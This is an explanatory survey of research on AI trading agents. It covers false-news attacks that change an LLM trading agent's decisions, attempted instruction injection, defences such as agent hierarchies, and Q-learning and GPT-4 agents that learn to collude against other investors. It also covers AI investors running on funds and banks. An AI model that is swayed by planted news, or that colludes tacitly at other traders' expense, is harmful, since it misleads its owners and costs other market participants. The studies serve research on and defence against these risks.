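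Large language models, which can interpret ordinary text, have made such trading available to individuals. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts to trade shares. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) tested how easily false news can change such an agent's decisions, using roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. The attacker in the tests could only post text publicly and had no access to the agent, its instructions or the market.

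The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from OpenAI. For each stock, it received recent prices, technical indicators and news, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold and set the number of shares. The researchers first recorded its decision without false news. They counted an attack as a success if the agent then chose a different action or number of shares, even if the change was not the one the attacker wanted. Without false news, none of 150 repeated decisions changed.

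False news succeeded in 62% of cases on average, across 3,750 decisions in which the researchers tried 25 false items on every stock, ten times each. Text that tried to give the agent new instructions succeeded in only 14% of cases. The agent had instructions to treat news as evidence, so it could resist an order to change its task and still be misled while doing that task properly. About 95% of the successful attacks changed the agent's action, and the rest changed only the number of shares. In a separate test with false reports of specific events, 87% of the changes went in the intended direction.

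Average success ranged from 34% for one stock to 87% for another, partly because the agent was easier to sway when it had been planning to do nothing. The researchers acknowledge that adding any block of text might affect a decision, and their test without false news could not rule this out. But some false claims lost all their effect when the researchers removed superficial signs of credibility and left the claims themselves unchanged, so the agent was reacting to how a report was written.

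A filter that checks only the text of each item does badly because genuine urgent news shows those signs too, and a false report can read exactly like a true one. Suppose 1,000 alarming reports arrive, 50 of them false, and the wording gives no clue to which. A filter strict enough to block 40 of the false reports would also block about 760 of the 950 true ones, so the agent would miss most of the news it is meant to act on. Filters designed to catch hidden instructions do not help either, because a false news report contains none.

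A stronger model was only a partial defence. On a selection of the most effective attacks, the success rate fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with the larger GPT-4o, and was 45% with GPT-5, a reasoning model. GPT-4o could reject claims that contradicted the indicators it was given, but those indicators did not contradict invented events. Testing only with labelled attacks can also miss a model's vulnerability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a label marked the false item as adversarial, but changed it 46% of the time when the same item looked like an ordinary headline.

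Dividing the work between several agents cut the deception's success rate from 75% to 9% when three analysts reported to a fourth agent, which passed a summary to the trader. The rate stayed at 74% when the analysts debated among themselves before the trader decided, apparently because the discussion turned the false report into a consensus. A firm can also check a report against independent sources or limit how much the agent may trade on an unconfirmed one, though Wang and Saxena did not measure the effect of either. Checking takes time, and news can lose its trading value within minutes.

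Changing the agent's decisions did not always lose the owner money. The researchers replayed two months of trading in six stocks for an account that held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false report made little difference to the final balance. Repeated false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average than it would have been, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but it also exposed the owner to larger temporary losses. Repeated false bad news cost the owner $309 on average. The 62% figure therefore measures how often an attacker could change the agent's decision, not how much money the owner would lose.

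The experiments used a simulator with fixed historical prices, so the agent's trades could not move them. The researchers placed no real orders and posted nothing false in public. Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents reading the same news through similar models might all sell within seconds and set off something like the flash crash. Quantitative funds with similar strategies sold together in August 2007, but the experiment ran one account at a time and could not test whether agents would do the same. The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on how much money they control and how many buy orders are waiting when they sell.

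## Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Some trading programs learn by trial and error how much to buy or sell, unlike the fixed-rule program at the centre of the flash crash and the language-model agents that believed false news. When several of these learning programs trade in the same market, each learns from prices that the others help to set. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates such a market. The programs in the simulation learned to compete less than self-interested traders should, although they could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

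The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the July 2025 version as a working paper, without peer review. In August 2026, Dou's web page at the Wharton School still listed it as "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Review*, which means the journal had asked for changes but not yet accepted it.

### The simulated market

In each period the market trades a new asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option on its last day. Four kinds of participant set its price:

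- Informed speculators know what the asset will be worth and choose how much to buy or sell. The main experiments have two of them.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash.
- Information-insensitive investors respond to the price but not to news. They buy more when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell more when it is above.
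- A market maker sets the price. It observes the total of the informed and noise orders but can't separate them, and it tries both to avoid holding a large inventory and to keep the price close to the true value.

A speculator's profit is the gap between value and price multiplied by the size of the order. A larger order earns that gap on more contracts but also moves the price towards the true value, which shrinks the gap for everyone. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its average, and each contract the speculators buy raises the price by $1.

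| Orders of traders A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |

The competitive outcome is for each trader to order four contracts, because neither can then gain by changing its order alone. A cartel would choose three each, which maximises their combined profit. But either trader could then earn $2 more by ordering a fourth contract, which would cost the other $3.

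### How the programs learn

In the simulations, the speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every possible order x in every situation s. After each period it updates one entry, for the order it has just made:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q in the next situation]

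The forgetting rate α is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profits. Dou and colleagues set α to 0.01 and ρ to 0.95. A situation consists of the previous period's price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values for each asset and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries.

The program usually picks the order with the highest estimated value, which researchers call exploitation. Sometimes it explores by picking an order at random, but it does this less often over time. Each program makes about 20 million random choices in total, an average of about 430 for each entry in the table.

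The researchers ran 1,000 separate markets for each experiment and let each one continue until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

### Profits and the quality of prices

The paper's measure of collusion compares the speculators' profit with two benchmarks:

ΔC = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

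ΔC is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, ΔC averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The two figures are consistent because two traders have little to gain from a cartel, which in the example would raise their profits only from $16 to $18, or 12.5%.

Dou and colleagues report that greater collusion lowers price informativeness and market liquidity and increases mispricing. They define informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders, and mispricing as the gap between the asset's value and its expected price. Liquidity is higher when a noise trader's order changes the market maker's inventory less. The figures below give a rough idea of how large these effects are. They are calculated from the model's formulas for two traders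 in a market with little noise, not taken from the simulations.

| Competition = 100 | ΔC = 0.75 | Full cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators' profit | 109 | 112.5 |
| Price informativeness | 77 | 56 |
| Mispricing | 125 | 150 |
| Market liquidity | 70 | 50 |

Collusion therefore reduces the accuracy of prices much more than it raises profits. The price moves two-thirds of the way from the asset's average value to its true value under competition, but 58% of the way when ΔC is 0.75. The fall in liquidity matters less than it seems, because in this setting the information-insensitive investors absorb almost every order and the market maker's inventory is tiny in all three cases.

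### Holding back and punishing

Two people who wanted to keep their orders at three contracts each could use a price trigger. Each would order three as long as the price rose by about $6, and return to four for a while if it rose by much more. A trader who ordered a fourth contract would gain $2 at once and then lose $2 in each period of renewed competition. If that lasted two periods, the losses would have a present value of $3.71 at the discount factor of 0.95, which is more than the $2 gained by cheating.

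A Q-learning program can't reason this way, but it can reach a similar pattern in stages. At first both programs choose orders at random. Large orders do well against a rival that often trades little, so their estimated values rise. As random choices become rarer, both programs choose large orders, which moves the price a long way and lowers the estimated values of those orders to the competitive level.

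Occasional exploration then produces periods with small orders and a moderate price change. After such periods, small orders turn out to be worth more than large ones, so both programs begin to choose them. This produces another moderate price change, and the pattern repeats. After a large price change, both programs still choose large orders, because a large order earns the most when the rival is also trading heavily. This response acts as an undesigned punishment.

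To test this explanation, the researchers let the markets settle and then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the speculators. When the order was only 0.25% of a speculator's average order, later trading didn't change. Orders of about 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led to similar bursts of heavy trading in the next period and weaker ones in the period after that. A trigger would produce this pattern, because the response would barely depend on the size of the shock once the shock was large enough. Neither program had cheated, so the punishment was a reaction to the price alone.

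The researchers then removed the previous price from the programs' inputs. ΔC fell to zero, which is strong evidence that this kind of collusion depends on using the price to monitor the other trader.

Monitoring fails when there is too much noise. If noise traders rarely buy or sell more than a tenth of a contract, a price rise of $7 instead of $6 shows that somebody ordered too much. If they often trade five contracts, the same rise is almost no evidence of that, because the noise traders could easily have caused it.

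Price-trigger collusion also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors, no matter how little noise there is. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, which makes it hard to tell from the price what each of them did. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders could not sustain it under either condition.

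### Abandoning a good strategy after bad luck

The programs still earned more than competitive profits in those markets, but for a different reason. Learning removed aggressive orders that the programs should have kept, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

In the earlier example, suppose trader B always orders three contracts and trader A is learning whether to order three or four. Noise traders buy five contracts, sell five or do nothing, with equal probability. When they buy, they push the price up and reduce A's profit. On average, an order of four earns $20 and an order of three earns $18. A starts with these averages as its estimates, always picks the order with the higher estimate, and ignores future profits. α is 0.9 instead of 0.01 to keep the sequence short.

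| Period | A's order | Noise traders | A's profit | Estimate for four | Estimate for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | $20.00 | $18.00 |
| 1 | 4 | Sell 5 | $40 | $38.00 | $18.00 |
| 2 | 4 | Do nothing | $20 | $21.80 | $18.00 |
| 3 | 4 | Buy 5 | $0 | $2.18 | $18.00 |
| 4 | 3 | Buy 5 | $3 | $2.18 | $4.50 |
| 5 | 3 | Sell 5 | $33 | $2.18 | $30.15 |

Good luck in period 1 makes the estimate for four contracts much too high, but A uses the same order again and the estimate comes back down. When bad luck in period 3 makes the estimate much too low, A stops using the order, so nothing corrects it. An order of three always earns at least $3, so its estimate stays above $2.18 and, without exploration, A will never order four contracts again.

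When α is 0.01, this error requires a run of bad luck, and exploration may correct it. But exploration relies on random trials, which are also noisy and become rarer over time. The error is most likely for large orders because noise affects their profits most. The program ends up behaving as if it disliked risk, although its only goal is profit.

If B goes through the same process, both traders order three contracts and earn $18 instead of the competitive $16. Ordering three is a mistake that costs each trader $2, given the other's order, but each gains more from the other's mistake than it loses from its own.

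The lender that refused all newcomers after a few unlucky defaults was stuck in the same way. Q-learning investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund also learn only from the choices they make.

### Which markets produce which kind of collusion

When information-insensitive investors were common, nearly all the simulated markets settled on price triggers if noise trading was low, and on over-pruning if it was high. When these investors were few, only over-pruning appeared, at any noise level. As noise increased from a very low level, ΔC first fell, because prices became harder to monitor, and then rose, because bad luck removed more of the aggressive orders.

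Giving more weight to future profits strengthens price-trigger collusion, since the threat of later punishment matters more, but has little effect on collusion through over-pruning. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues report that a higher forgetting rate increases profits from over-pruning, as the payoff sequence would suggest. They also find that the speculators profit mainly at the expense of information-insensitive investors when they use price triggers, and of noise traders when they over-prune.

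### What an audit of one program would miss

A firm that checked its own program for collusion would find that it aimed to maximise its own profit, sent no messages to rivals and had no instruction to cooperate. If the program used a price trigger, its records would show that trading heavily had lowered profits after a small price change but had been sensible after a large one, because others were doing the same. Numerical tests by Dou and colleagues suggest that neither program could gain by slightly changing its own strategy, although the outcome doesn't meet every requirement of the theoretical equilibrium.

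Another reason over-pruning is hard to find is that the program's estimates are about right for the orders it still makes, so predicted and actual profits agree. The mistakes are in its estimates for orders it no longer makes, and recent records contain no results for those. A risk manager might also welcome the program's cautious trading.

### Market makers and language models

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo simulated Q-learning market makers that compete to quote prices to clients who may be better informed. The market makers learned to allow for adverse selection, but they also charged a markup over the competitive price. The markup shrank as the number of market makers increased.

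These market makers are stateless, meaning they keep one estimate for each price and ignore earlier prices. They can't punish a rival for undercutting them last period, so their markup must come from the way they learn. In this respect they resemble the over-pruning speculators more than those that use price triggers, but the victims differ. A market maker's markup costs anyone who wants to trade, whereas speculators who hold back also make prices less informative.

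In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer mainly tested GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing products, not securities. Pairs of agents instructed in ordinary language to pursue long-run profit quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

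A language model has general knowledge about competition from its training, so it doesn't need millions of periods in one market to learn that undercutting can provoke retaliation. But the sellers in this experiment could see each other's past prices, whereas a trader has to infer what rivals did from a price that noise traders also affect. The result therefore doesn't show that language models would collude in a securities market.

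### Whether the result would survive in a real market

The experiments gave all the speculators the same algorithm with the same settings, but real firms use different methods and guard them closely. In their March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues describe identical algorithms as "instrumental, though not necessary" for collusion, and argue that firms' systems may be alike anyway because many build on similar underlying models. In the July version, they report that collusion persists across a broad range of forgetting and exploration rates. This is a limited answer, because changing those rates still leaves every program using Q-learning.

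The long training is another obstacle. If the programs traded once a second during American market hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion would take more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. This would save time, but each fund would have to simulate its rivals, and a program that had learned to respond to copies of itself might not respond to another firm's trigger. Separate training is less of an objection to over-pruning, which doesn't depend on such a match between firms. But in a simulator, a firm could retry the abandoned orders as often as it liked without losing money.

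The main experiments have only two speculators, and the researchers found that collusion weakens as the number grows. The model's formulas suggest that this is because breaking ranks takes longer to punish in a larger group. Ten traders in a perfect cartel would earn about three times their competitive profit, so they would have much more to gain from colluding than two would. But any one of them could roughly triple that higher profit for one period by breaking ranks. Cancelling that gain would take at least four periods of renewed competition, compared with two when there are only two traders.

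A better algorithm might also enter the market and take the profits. The researchers tested a version of this by letting each program learn its own forgetting rate as well as its trading strategy. In the March draft, a program could earn more if it alone switched to more advanced learning, but the others would then benefit from upgrading too, and competition would remove most of the profit. The programs often settled on less advanced learning.

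That reply applies better to firms already in the market than to newcomers. If a third informed trader joined the two who order three contracts each, and also ordered three, the price would rise by $9 and each trader would earn $9, the same as if all three were competing. The first two could protect their profits only if all three cut their orders to two, and the newcomer has no history of doing so. Because the simulations fix the number of speculators in advance, they can't show whether high profits would attract enough entrants to end the collusion. Entry would matter less if few firms could get the private information that the profits depend on.

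The assumption that every speculator knows the asset's exact value also makes collusion easier. After the period ends, each program can compare the price with that value and detect heavy trading. If firms had different and uncertain estimates, a firm might place a large order because it genuinely estimated a higher value, and a price trigger would be harder to sustain.

### Whether it is collusion

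In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the Wharton paper's language. By his count, the paper uses variants of the word "collusion" 322 times in 44 pages. He argues that the word is contradictory here, because to collude means to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, and the paper's abstract says that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent.

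The July paper had already defined collusion by behaviour, explicitly setting aside the intent that legal definitions usually emphasise. Under this definition, an outcome is collusive if the traders together earn more than competitive profits and each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. The outcome in which each trader orders three contracts meets both conditions.

The definition addresses Brown's point about consistency, but it is broader than some other economists' definition. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who found in 2020 that Q-learning programs could learn to keep product prices high, treat punishing deviations as essential to collusion. Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion in that sense. They argue it deserves equal attention because it is just as robust and has largely the same effects on profits and prices.

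The distinction between price triggers and over-pruning matters for the remedy. With a price trigger, rivals retaliate against a firm that trades more heavily, so the firm has a reason to leave its program alone. Over-pruning involves no retaliation, so a firm that discovered its program's mistake could earn more by correcting it, at least until its rivals did the same. This makes over-pruning closer to a shared error that happens to be profitable than to collusion, a term that describes the price trigger fairly well.

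The meaning of "collusion" also matters in law. American competition law covers collusion in financial markets, but enforcement focuses on communication and evidence of shared intent, and the simulated programs had neither. Dou and colleagues conclude that existing law leaves this behaviour largely unaddressed. A court that accepted Brown's meaning would probably agree that it does.

### Evidence from real markets

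No one seems to have documented learning algorithms colluding in a real securities market. The March draft by Dou and colleagues cites a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but his remark is not data. The draft also cites a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues as evidence that pricing algorithms can raise product prices. That study found higher margins at German petrol stations where competing stations had apparently both adopted such software, though the researchers had to infer adoption from how the stations changed their prices.

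People have limited competition in financial markets even when there were many competitors. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the American Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted many heavily traded shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. A large number of competitors is therefore less reassuring as a safeguard against collusion, but this case is not evidence about algorithms.

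Detecting collusion among learning programs would be harder. An investigator would need to know which firms used them and how much those firms would have traded under competition. Small orders could equally reflect caution, uncertain information or a wish to avoid moving the price.

Regulators have nevertheless begun to discuss the risk. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's article of the same name. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

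He returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He did not say that they had already done so. His warning is compatible with what he said in 2025, because collusion can cost other investors money without endangering the financial system. Dou told Fortune (2025) that market regulators such as the SEC aim to protect competition and efficiency as well as stability.

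## Runs and herding among AI investors

Investors who sell together usually hurt themselves, unlike trading programs that hold back together, which can profit at other people's expense. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of quantitative hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares that their models favoured and bet against others, so a general fall in the market should have had little effect on them. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) uses hedge-fund data and a simulation of one such strategy to investigate the losses. It proposes that at least one large fund sold its positions very quickly, probably because it had to raise cash or reduce risk. Its trades moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which put them under pressure too.

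In a follow-up using transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs of a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one from the opening of trading on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers temporarily committed less money, so sellers had fewer firms to trade with. This explanation relies on simulated strategies rather than the funds' trading records and remains a hypothesis. It is still a useful precedent for AI investors because separate firms seem to have built portfolios so similar that one firm's sale could hurt them all. A fund's tests on past data would have missed this danger if the data included no rushed sale of such a portfolio.

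### A run on a mutual fund

*Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026, tested whether AI investors would make such episodes more likely in a simulated mutual fund. A mutual fund pools investors' money and lets them redeem their shares for cash. To pay those who leave, the fund may have to sell assets at a poor price, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

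The simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to redeem or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Each redemption uses up 1.25 of the fund's assets, because the fund has to sell in a hurry. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The fraction is the share of assets left for each remaining investor. The table shows what one investor gets by staying, depending on how many of the other 29 redeem.

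| Strength of investments (θ) | Nobody else redeems | 20 others redeem | All 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

Whatever the others do, an investor does best to redeem when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when it is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77). In between, an investor should stay if enough others stay and redeem if enough others redeem, so both a calm market and a run can sustain themselves. Runs in this middle range are wasteful because everybody would have earned more if everybody had stayed.

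### Why Q-learning investors abandon sound funds

Anand and colleagues first had 30 Q-learning programs make the decisions. The programs learned separately for each level of θ and gave the latest result a weight of 0.1. They played for 500,000 periods, choosing at random less often over time, and the researchers repeated the process 25 times.

As long as the fund always paid the amount in the formula, the programs behaved sensibly. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, so they avoided a run in most of the middle range. They switched at the point where a program would break even by staying if each of the others were equally likely to stay or redeem. This threshold is natural because the programs all choose at random when they start learning.

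The researchers then made the fund risky. Its investments now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return is the same, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. But the programs redeemed far more often, even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. They switched to staying only when θ reached about 0.85.

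Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", a term Denrell and March coined in 2001 from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. The following sequence applies the programs' learning rule to a fund with θ = 0.8. At first everybody stays, and each program correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.6. Redeeming is always worth 1.

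| Event | Payoff from staying | New estimate for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.60 |
| Fund defaults | 0 | 1.44 |
| Fund defaults again | 0 | 1.30 |
| Third default in a row | 0 | 1.17 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1.05 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.94 |
| Everybody redeems | | 0.94 |
| One program stays at random, and the fund does well | 1.31 | 0.98 |

Five defaults in a row have a probability of only 1 in 3,125, but each level of θ comes up thousands of times in a simulation. Each default lowers the estimates of all the programs that stayed at the same time. Once a program's estimate of the payoff from staying is below 1, it redeems, and it gets new evidence about staying only from occasional random choices. Even a random choice to stay that succeeds may not raise the estimate above 1. With 29 others redeeming, the program that stays receives 1.31 instead of 2, and its estimate rises only to 0.98.

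As investors redeem, it also takes fewer defaults to make the rest leave. If 20 others have already redeemed, staying is worth 1.33 on average, and three defaults in a row bring an investor's estimate of that value below 1. If all 29 others have redeemed, one default is enough to do so.

Bad luck has a lasting effect here for the same reason as in over-pruning, which led trading programs to abandon large orders. Those programs earned more as a group, whereas the investors in the fund end up with 1 each instead of an average of 1.6. Anand and colleagues' summary for the ECB's research bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), calls the investors' result "lose-lose" and collusion "win-win".

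Several changes to the simulation affected how often the programs ran:

- With θ at 0.8, the programs first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming. Those that gave the latest result more weight did so sooner, while the slowest learners were still staying when the simulation ended.
- Paying investors 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, lowered the switching point by about 0.2. The programs then no longer redeemed when staying was always the better choice.
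- Runs became worse when the fund itself could run out of cash, although some of those who redeemed then got nothing. The switching point rose to about 0.95.

A program that kept experimenting at a constant rate would also correct its estimates. Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money. But a real investor would rarely need to experiment, because mutual funds publish their returns, so an investor who has left can see roughly what staying would have paid. The result therefore applies better to programs that learn only from their own payoffs than to programs also trained on published returns.

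### Language models in the same fund

The researchers also gave the decisions to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy received the payoff formula with all the numbers filled in and decided once. The risk of default made almost no difference to their decisions because the copies calculated average payoffs. They never withdrew from a strong fund.

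In the middle range, however, their decisions differed. Some stayed, reasoning that the others would see that staying was best for everybody. Others redeemed, reasoning that the others would be cautious, that the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or that redeeming protected them against the worst case. All had the same instructions, and the researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to produce different arguments. A second language model sorted the written reasoning into these types. This shows which arguments accompanied each decision, but the text may not fully reveal what caused it.

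Fewer copies redeemed when the researchers removed every reference to investing and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B". The researchers suggest that financial language makes the model more cautious, but they didn't test this explanation.

Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ helped them coordinate. They then all reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and their decisions closely followed the theoretical prediction. By contrast, when Q-learning programs in a fund without default risk received noisier estimates, more of them redeemed than theory predicts, but they no longer all did the same thing. Anand and colleagues conclude that even small differences in information can keep such programs from herding.

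The comparison between the two kinds of investor is uneven because the language models knew the payoff formula, while the Q-learning programs had to learn the payoffs from their losses. The experiment also used only one model of each kind and never put both in the same fund. Each copy of the language model decided only once, so none could react when others left.

### Bank runs among language-model agents

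Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, let language models react to one another over many rounds. Their simulator, called FRAIL, has three settings:

- In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money.
- In debt rollover, eight creditors have lent to a borrower whose assets pay out later than its debts fall due. Over seven rounds, each creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan.
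- In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14 units to start. They get their pledges back if it doesn't start within nine rounds.

The bank can survive if enough depositors stay. It holds 1.125 in cash and long-term assets that will pay 17.05, and it will owe depositors 16.71 at the end if none withdraw early, which leaves about 1.5 to spare. Once its cash is gone, it must sell long-term assets to meet withdrawals. Each unit withdrawn then uses up assets that would have paid 1.33 but reduces the bank's debt by only 1.114, a loss of about 0.22. The bank becomes insolvent when depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the original 15 units.

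In September 2026, the researchers tested seven models. They ran five simulations of each setting, with the same model playing every role. In the basic version, agents could see the previous round's finances for the bank, borrower or project but could not communicate. The bank failed in 77% of simulations and the borrower in 83%. Crowdfunding failed in only 23%, perhaps because a backer who hesitates does not damage the project for the others.

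| Model | Bank failures out of 5 | Borrower failures out of 5 | Bank failures out of 5 with depositor coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

These failures are consistent with the ECB experiment, because FRAIL's bank is in the middle range, where either outcome can sustain itself. DeepSeek's R1 also split in that range. When depositors decide repeatedly, the first few withdrawals weaken the bank and give the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw.

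The researchers chose settings in which failure was likely but avoidable, and the bank had no deposit insurance, so the 77% figure does not estimate how often real banks would fail. Even with more cash and better assets, only 3 of 20 banks survived in a test of four models. But the instructions reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals in earlier rounds might signal higher risk, which could have encouraged runs.

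The way agents gave their answers may also have contributed to the bank failures. Each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and the computer then used it to decide at random whether they withdrew. A depositor who says 7% every round intends to stay, yet has about a 58% chance of having withdrawn by the end of round 12. If all 15 did this, average withdrawals would be about 8.7 units, enough to make the bank insolvent. The agents were often much more pessimistic, and their stated probabilities rose towards 53%, so the method can't explain all the failures. The researchers have not yet reported a version in which agents choose directly whether to withdraw.

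### Three ways to commit

The researchers then let agents promise to stay, in three different ways. The simulator enforced each promise.

In the paid version, the bank, borrower or project founder promises a bonus to those who commit, which it pays only if it succeeds. The bonus counts as a debt. In the unpaid version, it asks for commitments without offering money, and those who sign can leave after giving notice. In the third version, depositors, creditors or backers form a coalition themselves. Members can see how much the others have committed and can vote to announce the total. They must give notice before leaving and can't rejoin. The failure rates below follow from the published results for all seven models.

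| Type of commitment | Bank | Borrower | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid agreement | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

Coalitions reduced bank failures the most, but unpaid agreements had only one more failure in 35 simulations. Results also varied widely between models, and all nine banks that failed with a coalition had GPT-5.6 depositors. With only five simulations per model and setting, even a result of no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 43%.

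Paying for commitments worked less well for banks and borrowers, partly because they offered bonuses sparingly and the bonuses added to their debts. In the main crowdfunding test, however, only payment persuaded Claude Sonnet 5 agents to start the project. When the project needed less money and offered a larger reward, the two unpaid methods worked more often than payment with these agents. Fu and colleagues argue that success depends on getting many agents to commit early. Simulations in which more than 45% of participants had committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when no more than 10% had. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the success, since a model that is more likely to stay is probably also more likely to promise to stay.

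Some of the benefit also comes simply from the fact that locked-in deposits can't be withdrawn. The bank becomes insolvent only after withdrawals of about 8.5 units, so it is safe once depositors have locked in a little more than 6.5. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. They may also have reassured the remaining depositors, whose stated probability of withdrawing stayed near 20%. But those depositors also saw a healthier bank, so the experiment can't separate confidence in the coalition from confidence in the bank's finances.

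### When many investors share a model

Investors that use similar models and data may make the same mistake at the same time, and so sell together without watching one another. Suppose 100 funds each estimate a share's value with a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average estimate has a typical error of 1%. If the funds all make the same error because they use the same model, the average still has a typical error of 10%.

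Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model AI investors whose errors are partly shared. Each investor's error is ρ times an error common to all AI investors plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error of its own. If ρ is 0.6 and both parts have a typical size of 10%, the average of 100 funds has a typical error of 6.05%. With 10,000 funds it is still 6%, because averaging cancels only the independent part.

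Meng and Chen combine these shared errors with performative feedback. A price that is too low can damage a company's real value, for example by making it harder for the company to borrow. Let p be the price and v the true value. In each period, the value moves towards the price by β × (p − v). The paper also describes AI systems retraining on prices that their own predictions have moved, but this equation represents only the effect of prices on real value. The strength of the whole loop is

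r = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI and λ′ is price impact, adjusted for the feedback. The loop multiplies extreme losses by

1/(1 − r)

This is the sum 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. If r is 0.25, an initial loss of 10% causes a further loss of 2.5%, then 0.6%, and the total approaches 13.3%. As with the selling program in the flash crash, the total would grow without limit if r reached 1. If either shared errors or feedback is absent, r is zero and nothing amplifies the loss.

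Using data on American institutions, Meng and Chen estimate that φ is about 0.70, ρ about 0.60 and β about 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. They derived the 18–54% figure from the model rather than from actual losses, and each estimate behind it is weak.

Meng and Chen infer the share of institutions using AI from the growing similarity of portfolios in quarterly holdings reports. But portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as more money following the same index. Using their similarity to measure AI adoption also assumes part of what the theory is supposed to explain. Meng and Chen estimate β from how long gaps between price and estimated value last. Such gaps can last because news spreads slowly or because the estimated value is wrong, even if prices have no effect on real value. They acknowledge that this estimate of β isn't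 causal.

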